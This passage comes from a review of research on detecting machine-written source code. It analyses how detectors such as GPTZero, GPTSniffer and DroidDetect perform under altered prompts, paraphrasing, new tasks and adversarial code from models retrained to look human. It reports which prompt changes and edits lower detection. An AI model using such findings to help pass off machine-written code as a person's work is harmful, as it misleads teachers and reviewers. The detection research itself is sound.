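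The last column gives half of each detector's baseline recall, which is the most accuracy it can lose when only the machine-written half of the programs changes. For GPTZero, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Its accuracy barely changed under any of the new prompts, but this doesn't show that it was robust to them, because it missed 99.8 per cent of ChatGPT's code at baseline.

The figures for human code hardly change across the thirteen variants because the human solutions and the threshold stayed the same. GPTZero's false positive rate is 0.73 per cent in all thirteen, and Sapling's stays between 52.0 and 52.2 per cent. The small differences arise because Pan and colleagues dropped a few problems, such as those where ChatGPT's reply to the altered prompt was not a usable program.

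DetectGPT is an exception, with a false positive rate that ranges from 68.8 to 73.4 per cent. It requires at least 100 words, so the researchers excluded shorter samples, and the number of problems left depended on how much ChatGPT had written. It was 3,925 when the prompt asked for short functions and 4,888 when it asked for unit tests. The false positive rate varied because the set of human programs changed. The recall figures also come from different sets of problems. The baseline covers 4,016 problems and the stopword version 4,674, so some of the drop in recall from 70.3 to 64.9 per cent may come from the added problems.

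### Requests for tests moved the scores both ways

Rewording the request had little effect. Removing stopwords from the request changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The largest change was in DetectGPT's accuracy, but the set of problems it was tested on had also changed. Telling ChatGPT to mimic a human lowered GLTR's recall from 36 to 32 per cent and Sapling's by half a percentage point.

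Prompts that changed the content of the program had much larger effects, raising recall for some detectors and lowering it for others. When the prompt asked for assertion tests, recall fell by 20 points for DetectGPT and 13 for Sapling but rose by 39 for GLTR. Average recall across the five detectors was 37.9 per cent with or without this request. When the prompt asked for unit tests, GLTR's recall reached 89 per cent, while DetectGPT's and Sapling's stayed within about a point of the baseline.

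Test code tends to repeat the same call with different values, which makes it easy for a language model to predict and could explain why GLTR flagged so much of it. People's tests are repetitive too, so GLTR could also mistake them for ChatGPT's, but the study could not check for this because the researchers added tests only to ChatGPT's programs. GLTR's accuracy rose from 50 to 77 per cent when the prompt asked for unit tests, but part of that gain probably came from separating programs with tests from programs without them, rather than from detecting authorship.

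In a real course, the assignment would usually require tests, so students writing their own code would also have to include them, which would be a domain shift. If GLTR responds to repetitive tests regardless of who wrote them, its false positive rate would rise along with its recall, and much of the gain in accuracy would disappear.

Accuracy can also fall below chance. When the prompt asked for test cases, DetectGPT flagged 50 per cent of ChatGPT's programs and 69 per cent of the human ones as machine-written, giving it an accuracy of 40 per cent.

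### Editing the names made code easier to flag

Sapling's recall rose from 73 to 88 per cent when single letters replaced both variable and function names, even though descriptive names are one of the most familiar signs of machine-written code. Recall also rose by 4 points for GPT-2 Detector and 5 for DetectGPT, but fell by 3 for GLTR. Adding dead code raised GPTZero's recall from 0.2 to 17 per cent. In every other version, GPTZero flagged no more than 3 per cent of ChatGPT's programs.

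Recall rose in 15 of the 20 combinations of four edits and five detectors. None of the edits was designed to exploit a particular detector, unlike those found in the search by Quiring and colleagues, which cut the accuracy of authorship attribution to 1 per cent. The results are consistent with the prediction that general rewriting does less damage than targeted rewriting, but they are a weak test of it because the detectors performed so close to chance.

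The higher recall doesn't mean that Sapling had become better at recognising ChatGPT's work, because only the machine-written programs had their names replaced with single letters. People sometimes use single-letter names too, especially in short contest solutions, so Sapling might also flag their code more often. Measuring that would require making the same edits to the human programs.

### Whether three variants deceived the detectors

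Pan and colleagues conclude that three of the changes enable students to "deceive most models": removing stopwords, asking ChatGPT to mimic a human and asking for assertion tests. They also conclude that these changes significantly reduce accuracy and recall for most detectors.

The paper is right that recall mostly fell, as it did for four of the five detectors in each of the three versions, but many of the falls were tiny. With about 5,000 programs per version, recall can differ by almost two points by chance. Removing stopwords lowered GLTR's and Sapling's recall by 2.1 points each, barely outside that range. GLTR's 4-point fall when ChatGPT was told to mimic a human is too large to be chance, but GLTR had already been missing 64 per cent of the programs.

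Asking for assertion tests had a larger effect. DetectGPT and Sapling caught noticeably less of ChatGPT's code, although they still flagged at least half of it. GLTR went from missing most of it to catching three-quarters. A student would not have needed a special prompt to evade GPTZero or GPT-2 Detector, since they had missed at least 90 per cent of the baseline programs.

The paper's significance tests don't support the claim either. For each detector, the researchers subtracted the baseline accuracy from the accuracy on each of the twelve altered versions, then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was zero. The test pools all twelve changes, so it can't show whether any one of them had an effect.

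Only GLTR's result was significant (p = 0.03). Its accuracy was on average 7.6 points higher on the altered versions than on the baseline, mostly because of the requests for tests and for code without comments. The other detectors' p-values ranged from 0.10 for GPT-2 Detector to 0.57 for DetectGPT. GLTR's result is weak evidence that the alterations improved detection, because even if they had affected none of the detectors, five independent tests would have about a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

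### Later tests of the same detectors

Two later studies ran some of these detectors on other code. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2024) tested all five on Python, Java and C++ programs by ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Starcoder2-Instruct, an open model specialised in code. Each detector's average accuracy was again close to chance, between 48 and 51 per cent.

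The detectors made very different kinds of errors in the two studies, however. On the test sets with ChatGPT's code, GPT-2 Detector flagged every program, whether written by a human or a machine, while in the earlier study it had flagged fewer than 10 per cent of either. Sapling flagged 12 per cent of ChatGPT's programs and 6 per cent of the human ones, down from 73 and 52 per cent in the earlier study. A teacher who read only one of the studies could conclude that a detector flags nearly every program, when the other study found that it flags very few.

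In the later results, GPTZero's false positive rate was 15 per cent in the comparison with ChatGPT, 0 with Gemini Pro, 60 with GPT-4 and 71 with Starcoder2-Instruct, although the human code came from the same three collections each time. Something other than the generator must have differed between the runs, perhaps the version of GPTZero or the way the researchers prepared the code. The error rates that Suh and colleagues report for individual generators therefore deserve less weight than their overall finding of near-chance accuracy.

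GPTZero did better in *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2024), a study since revised to include newer models. The researchers took Python functions and classes (which group data with functions) from open-source projects and had four models write counterparts. GPTZero again used a threshold of 0.5.

| Generator | Recall, functions | AUROC, functions | Recall, classes | AUROC, classes |
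|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.66 |

If half the samples were human-written, the published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 11 to 12 per cent for functions and 8 per cent for classes. As expected, these rates are steady whichever model wrote the other half. Sapling did poorly in a small trial on code by Claude 3 Haiku, with an AUROC of about 0.54, and Rahman and colleagues decided that a full test was not worth the cost.

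GPTZero is much more accurate on prose than on code. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account of its detector, reports tests on five kinds of writing, including essays and product reviews, with machine-written texts from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. The detector caught more than 97 per cent of the machine-written texts of each kind and flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the human ones. The tests on prose and code used different generators and probably different versions of GPTZero, so the gap does not show exactly how much accuracy is lost by moving to code. But recall was lower and the false positive rate higher on code, which matches the prediction in section 2 for a new kind of material.

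A likely reason is the training data. Adam and colleagues list eight categories of document, including 16 million news articles and 8 million web articles, but none for code. GPTZero also removes "extraneous whitespace" before scoring a document. If this includes indentation or blank lines, it discards layout cues that some code detectors rely on. According to GPTZero's help page, updated in October 2026, most of the training data is English prose by adults, and the detector sometimes flags "highly procedural text" as machine-written. Both sources describe the current product, which may differ from the version tested in 2023.

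Error rates also depend on the threshold. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPTZero's AUROC for functions by Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.76, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 58 per cent of them. Pan and colleagues give error rates at only one threshold, so we can't tell from their results how much a better one would have helped.

The results also don't rule out zero-shot detection of code. In *Codetector*, Adham, Duwe and Hoos (2026) tested five zero-shot methods on 113,776 code samples, with the machine-written code generated by 17 models. The newer methods had an average AUROC of about 0.83. They also found that detection could improve on problems published after the generators' training data had been collected. A model may reproduce a person's solution from its training data, and a detector that labels the copy human-written will be marked wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT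 may have trained on data similar to theirs, which could have lowered recall, but this wouldn't explain why DetectGPT flagged 72 per cent of the human solutions.

None of the five detectors in the 2023 experiment had been designed or trained to recognise code, so the experiment can't test the prediction that a detector trained on a single prompt loses recall when the prompt changes. Testing that prediction requires a detector trained on code from one prompt and tested on code from another, using the same programming tasks.

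## Code detectors tested on new prompts and new programming tasks

Detectors trained on code do much better than detectors designed for prose when the code they check resembles their training data. *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2023) compared its own detector, GPTSniffer, with GPTZero on 100 short Java programs, half of them written by ChatGPT. GPTSniffer labelled 99 correctly and GPTZero 64.

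In 2025, Pordanesh and colleagues tested GPTSniffer and three other detectors on about 6,000 Python tasks, changing the generator, the prompt and the kind of task. The detectors' performance dropped by far the most on new kinds of task. It seemed to drop hardly at all on new prompts, but the experiment could not show whether a detector trained on one prompt fails on another.

### How the two trained detectors work

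GPTSniffer adapts CodeBERT, a model pretrained on more than eight million pieces of code. It splits a program into tokens and passes them through CodeBERT's layers, which turn them into a single vector. A final layer turns the vector into a label. GPTSniffer has no hand-picked features, so it uses whatever separates the labelled examples.

Bukhari, Tan and De Carli (2023), in *Distinguishing AI- and Human-Generated Code*, chose their detector's features in advance. Some are simple counts, such as how often words, comments and keywords like `for` occur relative to a function's length. The rest come from the syntax tree:

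1. A parser turns the function into a tree, and the detector merges the parser's 102 kinds of node into 37 broader ones.
2. It lists the nodes in order, following each branch to its end before starting the next.
3. It counts every run of two, three or four neighbouring nodes and divides by the total number of runs. A function definition followed by its name and its parameter list gives two pairs, definition–name and name–parameter list.

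A classifier then learns which frequencies go with which label. The best classifier was XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees.

Bukhari and colleagues tested a detector on 542 C functions, 215 written by students and 327 by OpenAI's Codex models. Its accuracy reached 92 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for labelling everything machine-written. But all the functions came from one assignment, in which everyone completed the same dozen functions for a shopping list, so the result does not show how well the detector works on other tasks. For their 2025 study, Pordanesh and colleagues extended the detector to the full feature set of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues.

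### An early failure on unfamiliar sources

GPTSniffer failed on unfamiliar code in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on solutions to exercises from a Java textbook, about 600 by people and 600 by ChatGPT. They then tested it on 120 popular snippets from GitHub and 120 programs ChatGPT wrote in response to unrelated requests. It flagged all 120 of ChatGPT's programs as machine-written, but also 90 of the 120 human snippets.

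A shortcut may explain much of this. The human textbook solutions included a line naming their package, such as `ch_17.exercise17_06`, and ChatGPT never wrote one by default. A detector could learn from the training data to treat a missing package line as a sign of ChatGPT, and would then flag any GitHub snippet that lacked one. Nguyen and colleagues ran this test only on unaltered code, so the size of the effect is unknown.

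In other tests, they deleted the package lines. GPTSniffer's accuracy was still 100 per cent when it was trained and tested on textbook solutions without those lines, so plenty of other cues remained, as in the contest programs from which Arp and colleagues deleted the templates. When the GPTSniffer researchers mixed the textbook and GitHub sources before dividing them into training and test sets, accuracy on unaltered code was 94 per cent.

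The failed test changed the exercises, the human authors and the ChatGPT prompts at once. Pordanesh and colleagues' design makes it easier to separate the effects of such changes.

### From GitHub functions to contest problems

Pordanesh and colleagues used two sets of tasks. One has 3,042 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code from GitHub, and uses each function's documentation as the task description. The other has 2,984 problems from IBM's Project CodeNet, a collection of solutions from two programming-problem sites. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted every task, and the researchers kept only those for which all three produced valid Python.

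The sets differ in subject matter and in whether the programmers and the models had the same information. People who wrote the contest solutions saw the same problem statements as the models. The GitHub documentation was often cut short or out of date, so the original programmers knew things about the task that the models were not given.

Within each set, the researchers used four-fold cross-validation. They divided the programs into four parts, trained on three, tested on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The table gives F1.

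| Detector | Task set | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSniffer | GitHub functions | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| GPTSniffer | Contest problems | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bukhari | GitHub functions | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Bukhari | Contest problems | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The two zero-shot detectors in the study never scored above 0.71.

The researchers then trained each detector on one task set and tested it on the other. Code from all three generators appeared in both training and testing, so only the tasks were new.

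| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSniffer | GitHub functions | Contest problems | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| GPTSniffer | Contest problems | GitHub functions | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Bukhari | GitHub functions | Contest problems | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Bukhari | Contest problems | GitHub functions | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

GPTSniffer's F1 of 0.67 is what a detector would get by flagging every program when half are machine-written. When trained on GitHub functions, the Bukhari detector missed 57 per cent of the machine-written contest solutions. When trained on contest solutions, it caught most of the machine-written GitHub functions, but nearly three-quarters of the functions it flagged were human-written.

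### Working out the share of machine-written code

To calculate false positive rates from these precisions, we need to know what share of the programs in each test was machine-written, which Pordanesh and colleagues do not state. That share can't have been half in every test. If half the programs are machine-written and recall is 0.84, even a detector that flags every human-written program has a precision of 0.84/1.84, or 0.46. The Bukhari detector's precision of 0.27 is possible at that recall only if at most about 31 per cent of the programs were machine-written.

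For the tests within one set, accuracy gives a way to estimate the share. Write P for precision and A for accuracy, with r, f and b as before. The detector misses b(1 − r) of all programs and wrongly flags (1 − b)f, which equals rb/P − rb. These two kinds of error add up to 1 − A, so

b = (1 − A) / (1 + r/P − 2r)

On Gemini's GitHub functions, GPTSniffer had a precision of 0.84, a recall of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.89, so b, the share of programs that were machine-written, is about 0.46. Allowing for rounding, its results on all three generators fit a share between 43 and 50 per cent, which suggests roughly one human program for each machine-written one.

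If the tests on the other task set used the same even mix of human and machine-written programs, GPTSniffer flagged about 99 per cent of the human contest solutions and 95 per cent of the human GitHub functions. Its precision of about 0.50 in both directions supports this, because flagging nearly everything in an even mix would give that precision. But if only a quarter of the programs were machine-written, the same precision and recall would mean it flagged about a third of the human ones, which would still be a serious failure.

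We can't make such an estimate for the Bukhari detector. Its results within the GitHub set are consistent with about half the functions being machine-written, but in its later test on the same set that share must have been 31 per cent or less. The detector would have flagged practically all the human-written functions if the share was 31 per cent, and about a quarter of them if it was 10 per cent. This problem doesn't affect its recall, but it means that its precision can't be compared with GPTSniffer's.

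### Why the rules did not carry over

Program length can help identify a model's code on one kind of task but not on another. The researchers compared each machine-written program with the human one for the same task, using an effect size that reaches 1 when every pair differs in the same direction. On contest problems, the effect size was 0.76 for GPT-4o, 0.96 for Gemini and 0.97 for Claude. On GitHub functions, it was 0.06 for GPT-4o, 0.66 for Gemini and 0.70 for Claude. A detector that relied on length to recognise GPT-4o's contest solutions would therefore find length almost useless on its GitHub functions.

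The prompt may have created another shortcut for detectors. It told the models to provide Python code "as a function", but people solving contest problems can write a plain script. *MultiAIGCD* (Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen, 2025), whose human programs also come from Project CodeNet, found that models usually define at least one function, while several human programs define none. A detector trained on contest code could therefore learn to treat functions as a sign of machine-written code. Every item in the GitHub set is a function, so this rule would flag both human and machine-written code.

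Pordanesh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it covers only the move from contest problems to GitHub. GPTSniffer did just as poorly in the other direction, where functions can't separate the classes in the training data, so some other cue must have failed there.

CodeBERT's pretraining doesn't seem to have helped either. It included CodeSearchNet, the source of the GitHub functions, though without labels for who or what wrote the code. GPTSniffer still did slightly worse on those functions than on contest problems, even when it was trained on both classes from the same set.

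### Task set and generator as predictors

To compare the effects of tasks and generators, Pordanesh and colleagues treated each combination of task set and generator as a separate collection. This gave six collections to train on and six to test on, or 36 pairings for each trained detector. They fitted a random forest to predict precision or recall from the task sets, the generators and the detector.

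| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of task sets | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Importance of generators | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Importance of detector | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.78 | 0.46 |

A factor's importance is its share of the forest's total improvement in prediction. For precision, the task sets were more than eight times as important as the generators.

That ratio may be inflated, because precision also depends on the base rate. By the formula above, the Bukhari detector's results on contest problems are consistent with a machine-written share of 21 to 31 per cent, compared with about half on GitHub functions. If that share differed between task sets, some of the difference in precision would not reflect the detector's ability to recognise code. For recall, which doesn't depend on the base rate, the task set was still the most important factor, but by a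 smaller margin, and the forest explained less than half of the variation.

Pordanesh and colleagues say that the regression describes only their own experiments. Because those experiments used two task sets, the regression can't show how different a new task has to be before a detector fails. It is consistent with the direct tests, in which detectors performed much better on code from another model than on code for the other task set.

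These results support the prediction from attribution research that detectors' performance falls most on new kinds of tasks, with more errors on human-written code. GPTSniffer's recall stayed at 0.99, so testing it only on machine-written programs would not have revealed a problem.

### What the prompt experiment measured

Pordanesh and colleagues also wrote five new versions of the base prompt, the part of each request that contains instructions on how to answer. They call these validation-centric, minimalist, self-contained, strict output-only and testing-oriented. They picked 100 problems, half from each task set, and gave them to all three models with each new base prompt.

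The detectors' scores barely changed across the five prompts. GPTSniffer's recall averaged 0.99 with a standard deviation below 0.005, and its precision averaged 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The Bukhari detector's recall averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The paper concludes that the choice of base prompt has a "minimal effect" on the code and therefore on its classification.

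But the researchers again used four-fold cross-validation for the trained detectors, this time on the new programs, so each detector trained on code written under the new prompts before it was tested on more of it. This measures separability, or how well a detector tells human and machine-written code apart after training on examples of both. Testing for prompt shift requires measuring transfer, or how well a detector trained on code from one prompt works on code from another.

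A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose people comment half of their functions, while a model comments all of its own under prompt A and none under prompt B. The detector's only feature is whether a function has a comment, and half the functions in every test are machine-written.

| Trained on | Tested on | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | Prompt A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
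| Prompt B | Prompt B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Prompt A | Prompt B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Prompt B | Prompt A | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Separability is identical under the two prompts, but neither detector catches any machine-written functions when the prompt changes. Pordanesh and colleagues measured only the equivalent of the top two rows, so their steady scores don't show how well detectors transfer between prompts.

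The code can also change while the scores stay steady. In the example, the prompt reverses the model's commenting habits without changing the scores in the top two rows. *Code Roulette* (2025) measured changes in code directly by comparing the syntax trees of programs written in response to slightly different requests. It reports preliminary evidence that typos, synonyms and paraphrases in a prompt can each alter the resulting code.

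The zero-shot detectors needed no training on the new programs, and their recall varied more, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.08. Pan and colleagues also kept their detectors fixed and found that asking for unit tests changed GLTR's recall by 53 percentage points. Both results show that a new prompt can change the features some detectors use, but they don't show how a fixed trained detector would perform.

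The published table of results has separate columns for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, but each detector has identical scores in all three, including the standard deviations. GPTSniffer's F1 on the GitHub functions had ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 depending on the generator, so three independent measurements are unlikely to match this closely. The columns may repeat one set of pooled results. Either way, they can't show whether the new prompts affected one model more than another.

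### Writing new code and repairing old code

*MultiAIGCD* varies prompts on a much larger scale. Demirok and colleagues gave 800 contest problems to six models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder. The models wrote Java, Python and Go under three styles of prompt. One was a bare request, another told the model to act as a programming assistant or expert, and the third had the model rewrite the instructions in more detail and then follow its own version. The rewrite had to leave the problem description unchanged, so the task stayed the same under all three styles.

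Prompt style affected whether the programs worked. For Llama, rewriting the instructions gave the highest pass rates of the three styles in Python and Java but the lowest in Go. The effect of prompt style on detection is unknown, because Demirok and colleagues pooled all three styles in both training and testing.

They reported separate results for models writing a program from scratch, repairing a person's program that crashed, and correcting one that gave wrong answers. Repairs matter in practice because neither people nor models always write correct code on the first try. Pordanesh and colleagues ran the models' solutions to 25 contest problems, and GPT-4o's passed the tests on 13, Claude's on 12 and Gemini's on 6.

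The table gives results for CodeBERTa, a smaller relative of CodeBERT that Demirok and colleagues trained separately for each use. Each cell shows recall and then the false positive rate, both in per cent.

| What the model did | Java | Python | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the program from scratch | 99 / 3 | 95 / 6 | 96 / 8 |
| Repaired a crash | 76 / 14 | 62 / 15 | 70 / 12 |
| Corrected wrong answers | 77 / 17 | 77 / 23 | 76 / 15 |

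The detector had trained on repaired code, so these drops mean that repaired code is harder to distinguish from human code, not that the detector failed to transfer. The human programs stayed the same, but the false positive rate rose because each retraining produced a different detector.

*MultiAIGCD* labels a repaired program as machine-written, even though much of it may still be the person's own work. The human class also includes programs that crashed or gave wrong answers, and the researchers chose the programs to repair from among these. Two programs that differ by a line or two could therefore have opposite labels, and more varied training data would not remove that overlap.

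Demirok and colleagues also tested transfer between programming languages, keeping the problems and prompt styles the same. CodeBERTa's F1 on Go was 0.95 when its training data included Go, but 0.07 when it was trained only on Java and Python. Because more than half of the Go programs were machine-written, an F1 that low means it must have missed over 90 per cent of the machine-written ones. F1 fell less for Python, from 0.95 to 0.77, and for Java, from 0.98 to 0.79.

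### Direct tests of prompt shift

There is little direct evidence on how trained code detectors perform when prompts change. None of the experiments above trains a detector on code from one style of prompt and tests it on code from another while keeping the tasks and human programs the same. *CoDet-M4* (2025), a large dataset for training and testing detectors, acknowledges that its own prompts cover a narrow range and that this may "significantly impede" detection of code written under more diverse prompts.

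*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* tested a related task, identifying which model wrote a program rather than whether a model wrote it. Its classifier distinguished GPT-4o's C programs from GPT-4.1's with 97.6 per cent accuracy on programs held back from training. The 4,000 questions behind the dataset came from only 300 templates, so a held-back question could differ from a training question by as little as the size of an array. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on code written in response to new prompts. The test also included no human code, so it can't give a false positive rate or show that the differences between the two models would help to separate models from people.

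*Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) does include human code, from real students, but it uses language models as judges instead of trained detectors. The judges estimated how likely each answer to two programming exercises was to be machine-written. The generators received a plain prompt, a prompt with a persona, or one asking for beginners' mistakes and poor style. The persona made little difference. The effect of asking for mistakes and poor style depended on the exercise, even with the same judges. It raised AUROC from about 0.74 to 0.82 on one exercise and lowered it from about 0.85 to 0.76 on the other (values converted from the paper's effect sizes).

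Research on prose offers a better design. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) used six prompt styles, seven models and four kinds of writing. For each model and kind of writing, they trained a detector on each prompt style and tested it on all six. This gives a six-by-six grid in which the diagonal measures separability and the other 30 cells measure transfer. They ran similar tests across models and kinds of writing, and found that accuracy was near-perfect when training and test conditions matched but fell substantially when they differed.

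*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) suggests that, for detectors of machine-written prose, the form of the prompt may matter less than which model wrote the text. It compared two datasets based on posts from the same online debating forum. In one, models continued a text, and in the other they replied directly to a prompt. Detectors trained on either dataset and tested on the other did much better when the training and test texts came from similar models.

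That finding may not hold for code, where a prompt can add tests or turn a script into a function. *MultiAIGCD* includes programs for the same problems under three styles of prompt, which would allow a direct test. A researcher could train a detector on code from the bare requests and test it on code from the other two styles, keeping the human programs and the threshold the same.

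## Detectors tested on paraphrased code and code meant to look human

Detectors may also have to judge machine-written code that a model has paraphrased, or code from a model trained to write like a person. Two large benchmarks from 2025 cover these cases. The best detectors still did fairly well on paraphrased code, but detectors that hadn't been trained on code meant to look human missed at least a quarter of it, and most missed about half.

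### Paraphrased code in ten languages

For *CodeMirage*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 human-written files from GitHub, 1,000 in each of ten languages: C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. The files come from a collection assembled in May 2022, before AI coding assistants were common. Ten models wrote counterparts to these files: GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder.

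The researchers made the machine-written files in four steps:

1. A model summarised the human file, including the names of its main libraries, functions and variables.
2. A model wrote a new file from the summary, aiming for the same length as the original.
3. An automatic check rejected files that differed too much in length from the original or shared too much of its wording.
4. The model that had written the new file paraphrased it, changing names, layout and structure while trying to keep what the program did.

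Matching the lengths removes one of the shortcuts described in section 1. The researchers also compared the paraphrases with the human originals and found much of the same syntax and data flow. But unlike Quiring and colleagues, they don't describe any test runs, so some of the paraphrased programs may no longer work.

Each detector trained on 700 human files and 700 files written by a single model, all in one language, and was tested on the other 300 of each. The paraphrase test used the same detector, threshold and human files and replaced only the machine-written files, so any drop in performance came from lower recall.

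| Type of detector | Detectors | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | GPTSniffer, CodeT5+, RoBERTa | A language model retrained on labelled code | Best overall |
| Embedding-based | Embed-Code, Embed-AST | A random forest applied to a vector that represents the code or its syntax tree | Middling, but stable on altered code |
| Language model plus classifier | Raidar, BiScope | Measurements of how a model rewrites or predicts the code | Similar to the embedding-based detectors on unaltered code, with larger losses on altered code |
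| Zero-shot | LogRank, Entropy, Binoculars | Token probabilities | Worst overall |

*AICD Bench* reports that fine-tuned detectors such as CodeT5+ had an F1 above 0.80 on paraphrased code, a counterexample to the claim that paraphrasing makes code detectors fail. The paper shows most of the scores only as bar charts.

A detector with an F1 of 0.80 can still miss many machine-written files. With equal numbers of human-written and machine-written files, F1 = 2r/(1 + r + f), where r is recall and f is the false positive rate. A detector with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has an F1 of 0.95. If paraphrasing reduces its F1 to 0.80 and the false positive rate stays at 0.05, its recall has fallen to 0.70, so it now misses 30 per cent of the machine-written files instead of 5 per cent.

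The detectors would also have been little use to someone who could accept few false accusations. When Guo and colleagues set the thresholds to flag only 1 per cent of human files, recall was generally below 0.3. Each test had 300 human files, so 1 per cent is three files, and a few unusual ones can push the threshold very high.

### Why paraphrasing did limited damage

In most cases, detectors' performance fell more on code from a new generator than on the original generator's paraphrases of its own code. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model's paraphrases are still fairly close to its other code. If so, many patterns in a model's code persist when it is prompted to write differently, which was one of the two possibilities in section 2. LogRank and Binoculars were exceptions, and their performance fell more on paraphrased code. Both rely on token probabilities, which change whenever the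 wording does.

When an unfamiliar model both wrote and paraphrased the code, the average F1 across all ten detectors was only about 0.65 to 0.70. A detector that flagged everything would score roughly the same, although the fine-tuned detectors did better than the average.

Paraphrasing made little difference to the detection of code written by GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder. It reduced detection more for code written by reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering), such as o3-mini. Each model paraphrased its own code, so reasoning models may just be better at paraphrasing.

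These results fit the prediction from attribution research that general rewriting weakens detection less than rewriting aimed at a particular detector. The paraphrasing models were told to make the code look human, but they couldn't test their attempts against a detector.

### Models trained to write like people

In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a million code samples in seven languages, using 43 generators that include GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. About 15 per cent of the samples are "adversarial", or machine-written code intended to pass as human-written.

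Roughly half of the adversarial samples came from models prompted to write like a human. The rest came from Llama, Qwen and Yi models that the researchers had retrained to prefer human answers. The training data was 157,000 pairs of answers, each with one human and one model answer to the same request. This training makes the human answer in each pair more probable relative to the model's, so the retrained model's code gradually becomes more like the human examples.

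The table shows how detectors did on these samples and on human code. Three detectors appear twice, first as their creators released them and then after Orel and colleagues retrained them on the new collection. M4 originally detected machine-written prose, and Fast-DetectGPT is a faster version of DetectGPT.

| Detector | Training | Recall, adversarial code | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
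| GPTZero | As released | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | As released | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| GPTSniffer | As released | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| CoDet-M4 | As released | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| M4 | As released | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| CoDet-M4 | Retrained | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| GPTSniffer | Retrained | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| M4 | Retrained | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| DroidDetect-Base | Trained with adversarial samples | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| DroidDetect-Large | Trained with adversarial samples | 0.92 | 0.02 |

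As released, CoDet-M4 flagged human code at almost the same rate as adversarial code, which a model writes to imitate a person's. GPTZero flagged human code at more than four times the rate it flagged adversarial code. Fast-DetectGPT was best at telling the two apart, but it still missed half of the adversarial samples.

Retraining greatly reduced the false positive rates, but the retrained detectors still missed between 33 and 49 per cent of the adversarial code. DroidDetect, the researchers' own detector, missed only 8 per cent, which they attribute to having trained it on adversarial samples.

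DroidDetect also uses a newer language model, ModernBERT, which could explain some of the difference. It seems unlikely to explain most of it, because the retrained CoDet-M4 and DroidDetect-Base both had an average F1 of 0.99 across programming languages on ordinary code.

These figures are the closest so far to a test of prompt shift in trained code detectors, but they combine code from special prompts with code from retrained models. The retrained CoDet-M4 caught 51 per cent of the two halves together. Its recall on code from the human-imitating prompts could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 100 per cent, because it could have caught everything in one half and almost nothing in the other. Pan and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT to mimic a human barely changed recall, which suggests that the retrained models may have lowered recall more than the prompts did. This is weak evidence,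 because their detectors performed close to chance.

Changing the task could hurt detection at least as much as disguising the code. When Orel and colleagues trained DroidDetect-Base only on solutions to algorithmic problems, its F1 was 0.98 on other algorithmic problems but 0.50 on general software, even though no one had tried to disguise the code.

### Four labels instead of two

*AICD Bench* extends the Droid collection and includes a test with four labels: human, fully machine-written, hybrid and adversarial. Hybrid code is human code that a model has rewritten or completed. Half of the million test samples come from the same sources as the training data. The other half come from The Heap, which contains human code, and Swallow Code, which contains human-written Python programs that Llama 3.3 has rewritten.

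The best detector, again based on ModernBERT, had a macro F1 of 0.62. Each row of the table shows the percentage of one kind of code that the detector assigned to each label.

| Actual kind | Labelled human | Labelled fully machine-written | Labelled hybrid | Labelled adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 77 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| Fully machine-written | 3 | 78 | 13 | 6 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 58 | 39 | 1 |
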